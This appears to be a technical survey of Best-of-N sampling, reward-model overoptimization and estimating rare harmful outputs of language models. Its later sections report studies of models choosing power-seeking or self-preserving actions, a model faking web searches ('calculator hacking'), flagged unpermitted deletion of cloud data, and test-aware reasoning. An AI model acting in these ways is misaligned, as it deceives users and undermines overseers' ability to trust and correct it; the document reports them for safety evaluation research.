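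Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which show that one answer is better than another but not whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that Best-of-N may therefore return the least bad of many unacceptable answers, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

A minimum score helps less as N grows, since a single overrated answer can pass it. Rho and Lee instead add an "outside option" to the training data, so the reward model also learns what is acceptable. Their method draws answers in small batches and stops as soon as one is good enough. They report 70% fewer failures when they tuned the method for caution. When they tuned it for speed, it was over 22% faster than ordinary Best-of-N in a test based on film reviews.

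### Choosing N in practice

The reward model's score keeps rising after true reward has started to fall, so developers need some measurements of true reward to know when to stop increasing N.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the N at which true reward peaks. In one test, the researchers reversed the order of the highest-scoring answers, so that better answers in this group received lower scores. The reversal seldom affects which answer is selected when N is small, because the sample rarely includes two answers from this group, but it nearly always does when N is large. HedgeTune needs the true reward of every sampled answer, which is easy to obtain in an artificial test but expensive when people have to supply it.

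*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how people would rate Best-of-N answers from only one rated answer per prompt. The method is meant for companies that can sample from another firm's model but can't see its probabilities. For example, a car manufacturer might have drivers' ratings of single answers from an in-car assistant and want to know whether choosing the best of eight would have earned better ratings.

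Their method draws extra answers to each prompt, which don't need ratings, and uses the reward model to rank the rated answer among them. It uses this rank to calculate how many times as likely Best-of-N is to return that answer as the base policy is, which is the factor N × u^(N−1) from the derivation above. With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of 2.9, and one that beats half of them gets 0.5. Averaging the ratings with these weights estimates the average rating under Best-of-N.

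This simple average is noisy, so Schweisthal and colleagues combine it with a model that predicts ratings. They estimate the result of Best-of-N from the predictions, then use the weighted real ratings to correct the predictions' errors. In a synthetic test with N = 256 and a faulty prediction model, the estimate from predictions alone was off by 0.37 on average, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003.

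The estimates are still much less precise for large N. In the same test, the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256. Best-of-256 mostly returns answers from around the top 1/256 of the ranking, and only about four of 1,000 rated answers rank that high.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing N. The first picks the N with the highest estimated reward. The second, Safe Improvement, accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate. It picks the N with the largest improvement over a single sample that the data support with confidence, and uses a single sample if there is no such improvement. With enough data, the chance that Safe Improvement makes the average result worse than a single sample is at most a level the user sets, such as 5%. The guarantee covers only the average, so answers to some prompts may still get worse.

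The researchers tested both rules on GSM8K, where the answer key supplied the true reward. One older reward model's scores for the selected answers rose with N for all three language models tested, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using 256 samples often gave worse results than using one. Both rules made fewer harmful choices, and Safe Improvement made the fewest.

These tests didn't use human ratings, and using them would again raise the problem of what the ratings measure. If the car manufacturer uses drivers' ratings, it will find the N whose answers drivers like best. To find the N that gives the most accurate answers, it would instead have to pay experts to check a sample of answers.

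## What theory guarantees, and how its predictions were tested

Without measuring true reward, one can only guess which N to use, but mathematical guarantees can bound how bad the result can be. Huang and colleagues derive such bounds by treating both the language model and the reward model as black boxes. In each query, an algorithm draws an answer from the base policy and learns the answer's probability under that policy and its score from the reward model. They measure an algorithm's computation by N, the number of queries it makes.

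The results concern a single prompt and depend on two quantities. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how much the base policy's probabilities would have to rise to match those of a better comparison policy. The second quantity, ε², is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over answers drawn from the base policy. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, where it is off by 1, then ε² = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01.

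ε² is an average over the base policy's answers, so it mostly reflects typical ones. A reward model can have a tiny ε² and still be badly wrong about the rare answers that a search through many samples turns up.

### A limit for every method

Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, however many queries it makes, there are problems on which its regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Regret here is the comparison policy's average true reward minus the algorithm's. The theorem applies when C is at least 16, but a smaller example shows where the square root comes from.

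Suppose the base policy divides its probability equally among ten kinds of answer. The reward model gives all ten the same score, but one kind is actually 0.032 better than the others. The reward model is then off by 0.032 on a tenth of the answers, so ε² is about 0.0001. A policy that always gives the better kind has C = 10. An algorithm can't tell which kind is better, because its queries return the same results whichever it is. Any algorithm must return at least one of the ten kinds no more than a tenth of the time, and that kind could be the better one. Its regret is then about 0.03, which is √(10 × 0.0001).

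More samples don't help, because the reward model gives every sample the same score. Halving the reward model's error would halve the limit, and so would cutting the base policy's coverage coefficient to a quarter.

For right-or-wrong problems, C is at best 1/p. With p = 1%, the earlier verifier, which accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, has C = 100 and ε² = 0.0198. The product C × ε² is 1.98, which is also the number of wrong answers the verifier accepts for each right one. An ε² of about 0.02 is therefore not small when correct answers are this rare.

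The limit describes the worst case, so results on a real task may be much better. It also applies only to methods that sample answers, score them and look up their probabilities. It doesn't cover methods that use other information, such as the model's internal representations or human checks of a few answers.

### The guarantee for Best-of-N

For Best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

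C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

once N is somewhat larger than C × log(1/ε). The first term covers the risk that the samples include nothing as good as the comparison policy's answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the risk of choosing an overrated answer, and it grows.

The table shows both terms for C = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring the constant.

| N | C × log(1/ε) / N | √(N × ε²) | Sum |
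|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The terms are equal near N = 277, at about 0.17 each, while the limit for any method is about 0.03. At N = 10,000 the second term reaches 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The second term grows because Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the base policy. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 277 by 0.17, which again gives ε² = 0.0001. A set of 277 samples has a 63% chance of containing such an answer. If its inflated score is the highest, Best-of-N returns it and may lose up to 0.17 in reward. With 10,000 samples, the danger is a reward model that is completely wrong about one answer in 10,000. The samples again have a 63% chance of including such an answer, and Best-of-N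 may then lose the whole reward.

Even with the best N, the guarantee shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, whereas the general limit shrinks in proportion to ε, the reward model's error. Reducing that error by a factor of 1,000 would lower the limit 1,000-fold but the Best-of-N guarantee only 100-fold. A better proof can't close this gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with good average coverage on which Best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

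However, the bad problem may be different for each N. The theorem therefore rules out a formula that picks a good N from C and ε alone, but not finding a good N by measuring true reward on the task itself, as Schweisthal and colleagues do.

### Average and uniform coverage

The coefficient C is an average of probability ratios, so a few ratios can be enormous even when C is moderate. If C = 10, up to 1% of the comparison policy's answers can have a ratio of 1,000 or more, and a few hundred samples will probably miss these answers. The share of answers that N samples are likely to miss may fall only in proportion to 1/N, which is why the first term of the bound falls so slowly.

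Uniform coverage is the largest ratio. If no ratio exceeds 10, then 50 or 100 samples will almost certainly include something as good as an answer from the comparison policy, and the risk of missing out shrinks exponentially. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee in this case:

e^(−N / largest ratio) + √(N × ε²)

again up to a constant. With a largest ratio of 10 and ε = 0.01, N can be as low as 46, and the sum is about 0.08 instead of 0.33. Apart from a logarithmic factor, Best-of-N then matches the general limit.

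The two measures are equal for right-or-wrong tasks, where every ratio is 1/p, but they can differ greatly when quality is graded. Suppose quality has a normal distribution under the base policy, and the comparison policy has the same distribution shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. The average ratio is e^(1.5²), or about 9.5, but there is no largest ratio, because the ratio rises without limit as quality increases. Best-of-N's strong guarantee therefore applies to a mathematics test with an answer key, but often not to advice or essays.

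### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that reaches the general limit, up to a constant, when only average coverage is good. They call it InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls how far the algorithm may move away from the base policy, so that N no longer has to do this job as well. The steps are:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
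2. Find a threshold λ such that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the N answers equals 1. This expression is the weight of an answer, so answers that score below λ have a weight of zero.
3. Compute M = (1 − λ)/β, the highest weight that any answer could have.
4. Draw new answers one at a time and accept each with probability weight/M. Return the first one accepted.
5. If N answers go by without an acceptance, return one more answer unscreened.

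Suppose ten answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0, and β = 0.1. The threshold is then λ = 0.5, because the answers above it have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which average to 1 over all ten. The highest possible weight is M = 5, so the algorithm accepts an answer that scores 0.9 with probability 80% and one that scores 0.6 with probability 20%. If the ten scores are representative, the algorithm accepts an answer after five draws on average, and that answer scores 0.9 about 40% of the time.

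The weights come from maximizing the average score minus β times a penalty called the χ² divergence. Huang and colleagues define this divergence as half of (C − 1), with C calculated for the algorithm's own answers. The penalty is therefore larger when the algorithm relies more on answers that the base policy rarely gives, where the reward model has been checked least.

An answer's probability can rise by at most a factor of M, which is never more than 1/β + 1, regardless of N. With β = 0.0032, for example, no answer can become more than about 320 times as likely. If the reward model wrongly gives the top score to one answer in 10,000, the ideal version of the algorithm returns such an answer at most about 3% of the time, whether N is 10,000 or 10 million. Best-of-N would return one almost every time by N = 100,000. Extra samples only make the algorithm's estimate of λ more accurate and the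 algorithm less likely to reject every sample.

The guarantee, up to a constant, is that regret is at most

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

once N is large enough. A small β makes the last term large, because the algorithm trusts the scores too much. A large β makes the middle term large, because the algorithm stays too close to the base policy. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.0032, and each of the three terms is about 0.03.

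True reward can still fall as N grows. If the algorithm starts out above its guaranteed level, it may lose that advantage, but it won't fall below that level.

The guarantee requires about 3,300 samples in this example, compared with 277 for Best-of-N's, ignoring constants in both cases. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reach the general limit on every problem with far fewer than 1/ε samples, which is 100 here. The best β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know.

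The more common penalty is the KL divergence, which gives each answer a weight proportional to e^(score/β) and can make an answer up to e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times, compared with 11 for the χ² penalty. Simulating the KL version by accepting and rejecting samples may therefore take exponentially many samples. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had also shown that in some cases no choice of β lets the KL version reach the general limit.

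### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, 512 MATH questions, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and simulated repeated runs by drawing random subsets of the answers 50 times. They scored the answers with four reward models. The smallest was OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest was ArmoRM, which Brown and colleagues had also used.

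The table gives the results on GSM8K with N = 8,192. Each figure is the relative change from the accuracy of a single sample, so a 10% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%.

| Base policy | OASST, Best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, Best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | +0.87% | +13.12% | +12.44% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | +0.25% | +5.87% | +4.79% |
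| Llama-3-3B | −4.35% | +5.20% | +30.49% | +29.66% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10% | +4.15% | +63.69% | +53.19% |

With the weakest reward model, selecting from 8,192 answers was worse than not selecting at all, and pessimism prevented the loss. With ArmoRM, a good reward model, Best-of-N did slightly better than pessimism in three cases and much better with Mistral.

Many of the differences could be noise. The paper compares the methods on 44 combinations of base policy, task and reward model. If we treat the reported standard errors as independent, only six of the differences exceed two standard errors. Pessimism did better in five of those, all with OASST, and Best-of-N did better in the sixth, with Mistral and ArmoRM on GSM8K.

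The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best-performing β for each result but fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They found that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N performed about as well as pessimism, as the theory predicts for right-or-wrong tasks. When they varied β with Mistral, pessimism lost less accuracy at large N than Best-of-N across a fairly wide range of values, but they usually had to tune β to avoid the loss entirely.

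Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K question suggest why Best-of-N did so well with ArmoRM. The highest-scoring of all these answers was correct, so Best-of-N picks it once the sample is large enough to include it. The average squared error ε² doesn't capture this, because it counts an underrated wrong answer as an error even though underrating it does no harm to selection. For such a reward model, the bound overstates how badly Best-of-N can do, and pessimism is unnecessary.

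These experiments confirm the theory's general prediction that, with a poor reward model, Best-of-N gets worse at large N while pessimism mostly doesn't. They don't test its quantitative predictions, since Huang and colleagues didn't estimate C and ε² for these tasks and compare predicted and measured regret.

They also tried 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2, where quality comes in degrees and pessimism should have its clearest advantage. GPT-4o-mini judged the selected answers against single answers from the same base policy. To save money, they repeated each test five times instead of 50. The results were too noisy to separate the two methods, so they didn't show whether pessimism helps with graded answers, the case that motivated it.

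### When Best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that whether Best-of-N is suboptimal depends on what one measures. They replace all three of the main quantities that the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, used.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the base policy |
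| Reward model's error | Average squared error of the scores | How often the scores rank two answers wrongly |
| Coverage | Average ratio of probabilities | Share of the comparison policy that M samples can't reproduce |

Win rate is the chance that the chosen answer is better than a single answer from the base policy, with ties counting as half. Sriraman and Block prefer it because people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them, and developers usually train reward models on such comparisons. They argue that if nobody ever observes a numerical true reward, it isn't clear that one exists. Squared error is also an odd measure because doubling every score changes it but doesn't change which answer Best-of-N picks.

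Their coverage measure adds up the probability by which the comparison policy exceeds M times the base policy:

excess at M = Σ max(0, q(y) − M × b(y))

For a right-or-wrong task with p = 0.1 and a comparison policy that always answers correctly, the excess is 0.5 at M = 5 and zero for M ≥ 10.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that the win-rate regret of Best-of-N is at most about

N × (pairwise error) + (excess at N)

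They also prove that no method can beat the best value of this kind of sum on every problem, so Best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof of this limit assumes that no single answer has a positive probability, which is a reasonable approximation for long answers but not for one-word ones.

The conclusions differ because win rate and average true reward treat rare answers differently. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and all the others fall between 0 and 0.1. A method that always returns an answer from the top 1% has a win rate of at least 99%. A method that always returns an answer with a reward of 1 has a win rate of 99.95%, less than one percentage point higher, but its average true reward can be almost 0.9 higher. The problems on which Best-of-N does poorly in the earlier theory involve rare answers with large differences in reward, which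 hardly affect win rate.

Sriraman and Block call the earlier result an artifact of its assumptions, but also say that the two papers don't formally contradict each other. Their appendix supports a more balanced view of the two results. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a huge squared error. A model can also have a tiny squared error and misrank many pairs, if half of the answers are almost equally good and slight noise scrambles their order. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average true reward.

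Which theory applies therefore depends on what users need. Win rate is a natural measure for a chat assistant whose answers people compare side by side. It is less suitable when it matters how much worse one answer is than another, because a losing answer counts the same whether it is slightly clumsy or dangerous.

Best-of-N can still overoptimize under the new assumptions, because N multiplies the pairwise error. To address this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, this means picking at random from the top 20. The error term becomes M × (pairwise error), which doesn't grow with N. Unlike pessimism, this method doesn't need a threshold fitted to the scores or a second round of sampling. They also construct problems on which pessimism's win-rate regret is worse than this method's by an arbitrarily large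 factor.

M still has to suit the task, as N does for Best-of-N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

Sriraman and Block extend their analysis to benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which compare answers with those of a strong model like GPT-4. The extension also assumes that no answer is more than L times as likely under the strong model as under the base policy, and the reward-error part of the regret bound grows in proportion to L. This assumption is uniform coverage applied to the strong model, and Sriraman and Block consider such conditions unlikely to hold for long answers. They leave open whether the result needs it. The paper contains no experiments, so the evidence that Best-of-N works in practice still comes from results like those in the GSM8K table.

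### Soft Best-of-N

Soft Best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(τ × score). At τ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as τ grows the method approaches ordinary Best-of-N. The next table applies the four methods to the ten scores from the earlier example, treating them as the full range of scores the base policy produces.

| Score | Best-of-N | Soft Best-of-N, τ = 10 | Pessimism, β = 0.1 | Random pick from the top fifth |
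|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 63% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 9% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive bounds on this method's regret and on its KL divergence from the base policy. They report theoretical and experimental evidence that smoothing the choice reduces overoptimization, especially with a poor reward model. This fits the OASST results, where a less decisive method also did better.

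Their analysis assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward model gives its maximum score to at least one possible answer. For reward error, Aminian and colleagues use a weighted version of the squared error that depends on τ. At τ = 0, it is the ordinary average that Huang and colleagues use. As τ grows, large errors count for more, until only the largest error on any answer matters. The closer the method comes to Best-of-N, the more the analysis requires of the reward model on its very worst answer. (They also define overoptimization as any nonzero reward error, which is much broader than a fall in true reward.)

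They also show that KL divergence alone guarantees little. If the scorer is the true reward and rewards lie between 0 and 1, selection can raise the average reward by at most √(KL/2). For Best-of-N with four samples, this limit is 0.56. From about 20 samples on, it exceeds 1 and is no longer informative.

As N grows with τ fixed, soft Best-of-N approaches the KL-penalized policy, in which an answer's weight is proportional to e^(τ × score). More samples therefore eventually stop increasing the pressure on the reward model, as with pessimism. But an overrated answer can gain exponentially more before that point than it can under pessimism if τ is large.

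### Adapting to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, assume that neither soft Best-of-N nor pessimism suits every prompt. They favor soft Best-of-N, which pursues rare high scores more aggressively, when very few of the sampled answers score close to the maximum. They favor pessimism when many do, because they expect the reward model's errors to decide which of these answers scores highest.

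Hsu and colleagues assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). One answer in 100,000 then scores above 0.9 when κ = 0.2, compared with about a third of answers when κ = 2. They call a large κ a "heavy tail", although the term usually refers to extreme values that are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Their method, Best-of-Tails, has four steps:

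1. Draw N answers, score them, and sort the scores.
2. Estimate κ from the top √N scores, by comparing how far each of them and the next score down fall short of 1.
3. Convert κ into a setting α between 1 and 2, using α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value for the task.
4. Pick one of the N answers at random, with a weight of [1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

For example, suppose there are only two top scores, 0.98 and 0.96, and the next score is 0.92. Then κ is about 1.04, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.91, close to the pessimistic end. If the three scores were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47, α would be 1.28.

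The constant λ sets how strongly an answer's score affects its weight. With λ = 0.1 and α close to 1, an answer scoring 0.9 has about 55 times the weight of one scoring 0.5. This ratio falls to 2.5 at α = 1.5 and to 1.7 at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues say that α = 2 gives InferenceTimePessimism, but the formulas differ. Huang and colleagues subtract a threshold that depends on the prompt, so their algorithm can reject low-scoring answers outright. In the ten-score example, an answer scoring 0.5 had zero probability of being selected. Without the threshold, the weights are nearly equal, so the method hardly favors high-scoring answers. If the experiments also used this simpler formula for pessimism, that may explain part of its apparent caution.

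The theoretical argument for adapting α compares upper bounds on regret for very small and very large κ, but a method with a lower upper bound doesn't necessarily have lower regret. The estimate of κ also uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't show whether the high scores are wrong.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU with three of the base policies and all four reward models from the earlier experiments. They generated 4,096 answers per prompt, selected from up to 1,024 of them, and averaged the results over ten trials. As N grew, Best-of-N and soft Best-of-N tended to gain accuracy and then lose it, while pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than pessimism and did not show the later decline.

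They found a similar pattern on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The estimated κ varied widely between prompts, which supports adjusting the method to each prompt. But the "true" reward came from another reward model, so, as in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment, the two reward models may share errors that people would notice.

Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of κ are noisy with fewer than 50 samples, that the formula for α is a rule of thumb, and that κ₀ and the number of top scores need tuning. Scores that form several clusters can also distort the estimate. A good reward model may well produce such clusters on right-or-wrong questions, with correct answers in one cluster and wrong answers in another.

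## Rare harmful answers across many samples

Bounds on average quality barely constrain the rarest answers, some of which may be dangerous. A language model that solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts may also give a harmful answer once in a million, and the chance of seeing either in repeated attempts is calculated the same way. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, ten million queries produce ten harmful answers on average, and the chance of producing none is about 1 in 22,000. But a test with one million queries has a 37% chance of finding no harmful answers.

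*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured this kind of coverage on 313 harmful requests. It compared each model's greedy answer with 10,000 samples per request, and another language model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
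| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five are small open models that had already been through safety training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such training as pushing undesirable answers into the tail of the distribution, where they are hard to find in testing but can still appear when a model is widely used.

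Some of the hits may be the judge's mistakes. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would have at least one false hit. The two lowest figures in the last column suggest that its error rate was much lower, at least on those models' answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that coverage of harmful answers follows aggregate curves similar to those for mathematics in most of the models they studied.

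### One selected answer or every answer

Someone looking for a proof needs only one good sample and can discard the rest. But a company that answers ten million queries with one sample each sends every sample to a user, including the rarest failures.

Best-of-N lies between these cases, because the user sees one answer out of N. Whether selection reduces harm depends on how the scorer ranks harmful answers. As shown earlier, if an answer outscores a share u of the model's answers to the same prompt, Best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). The table shows the results for N = 16 and a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million probability on every query.

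| Share of answers that the harmful one outscores | Change in its probability | Expected harmful answers in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | none | 10 |
| 50% | × 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 80% | × 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 90% | × 3.3 | 33 |
| 95% | × 7.4 | 74 |
| Nearly 100% | × 16 | 160 |

Selection makes harmful answers more common if the scorer ranks them above more than about 83% of other answers. A scorer that gives them mediocre scores almost eliminates them, while one that ranks them near the top makes them up to 16 times as common. The second outcome is quite possible, because when a model nearly always refuses a dangerous request, a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness may score the rare answer that complies above the refusals.

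How well selection works also depends on how the risk is spread over queries. An average of one in a million could mean that every query carries the same tiny risk, or that one query in a million gets a harmful answer every time. Both lead to ten harmful answers in ten million queries. But in the second case, all 16 samples for that query are harmful, so no scorer can select a harmless one. Repeated sampling on a small set of test queries would also miss the risk unless the set included one of those queries.

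### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst queries in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. They work with each query's elicitation probability, which is the single-attempt success rate p with the unwanted behavior counted as the success. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every query in the test.
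2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the predicted p of the worst query among n.

A straight line on this scale means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases would lower it to 3.9, so the worst query in 100,000 should have p of about 0.02, which is 20 times the highest risk in the test.

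The line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type. They motivate this by analogy with how a model's loss falls during training, which is a reason to try the assumption but not a proof.

They tested the method on two Claude 3 and 3.5 models and the corresponding base models, with 100,000 generated queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all test queries, not just the riskiest ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

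| What they forecast | Typical error, ten riskiest queries | Typical error, all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Using only the riskiest queries clearly works better, but a 50-fold error is still large. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 72% of the forecasts across all settings. If the 50-fold average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average, even if all of the 72% were off by the full factor of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms.

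The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the method that used all queries. Overestimates are safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

To save computation, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, in most of these experiments. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so these figures understate the real risk. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

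They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the other method. When no prompt in the test had produced a probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently without a list of options.

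Three limits matter for real deployments:

- The line depends on ten queries, so a different test set can give a quite different forecast.
- The test queries came from the same source as the "deployment" queries. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails.
- The deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues say that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude. In one application, they also found that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

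### Tests on newer models

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. They rephrased 309 requests 25 times each, then used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries as a test set to predict how likely the rest were to include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy because the rest were only 2.3 times as numerous as the test set, and the random split could put rephrasings of the same request in both.

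Their results also show that rephrasing a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is why the choice of test queries matters so much.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checks forecasts for much newer models against real use. The OpenAI researchers took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After release, they measured the same behaviors in real conversations. They compared 60 pairs of predicted and measured rates, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

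The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools respond.

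Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The same automated graders produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so the comparison can't reveal misbehavior that the graders always miss.

This study tests whether results on test queries carry over to later use, which Jones and colleagues had to assume. It doesn't test extrapolation to rarer events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

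OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same approach to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

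These counts are too small to give precise rates. Allowing only for chance, 34 flags are compatible with a true rate between about 0.043% and 0.088%, or 4,300 to 8,800 flags in ten million similar tasks. Zero flags at the highest level are compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 at 95% confidence, or about 550 cases in ten million tasks. The true number may well be zero, but 54,218 tasks are too few to show that. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so it might behave differently in real use.

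### Why coverage of good answers doesn't measure safety

A model can become better at producing good answers and also more likely to produce harmful ones. Suppose model A gives a good answer 10% of the time and a harmful one once in a million, while model B gives a good answer 50% of the time and a harmful one once in 10,000. With 16 samples, B has nearly 100% coverage and A has 81%. But if each model answers ten million queries once, B gives about 1,000 harmful answers and A gives about ten.

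The coverage coefficient also doesn't distinguish harmless wrong answers from harmful ones. It averages the ratio q(y)/b(y) over the better policy's answers, so answers that this policy never gives don't affect it. If a model is right half the time, the coefficient is 2 whether its other answers are harmless mistakes or dangerous instructions.

According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), models that all exceed 99.9% accuracy on a task can still differ by a factor of up to 2.4 in their estimated failure rates.

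Model B might still be the safer choice with Best-of-16. Its expected number of harmful answers would fall from 1,000 to about 0.5 if its scorer ranked them in the middle, while model A's would rise from ten to 160 if A's scorer ranked them at the top. A developer comparing the two systems therefore has to measure how often each one returns a harmful answer after selection, on queries like those it will receive, and multiply that rate by the expected number of uses.

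To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million selected answers are harmful, a developer needs about three million selected answers with no harmful ones among them. With Best-of-16, that means generating 48 million samples. To show that ten million uses would lead to fewer than one harmful answer on average, the test would need 30 million selected answers, three times as many as the deployment.

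Researchers are therefore looking for ways to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for their overrepresentation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides a rare event into stages. For example, one answer in ten might exceed a certain length, and one in ten of those might exceed a greater length. After four such stages, the event has a probability of one in 10,000.

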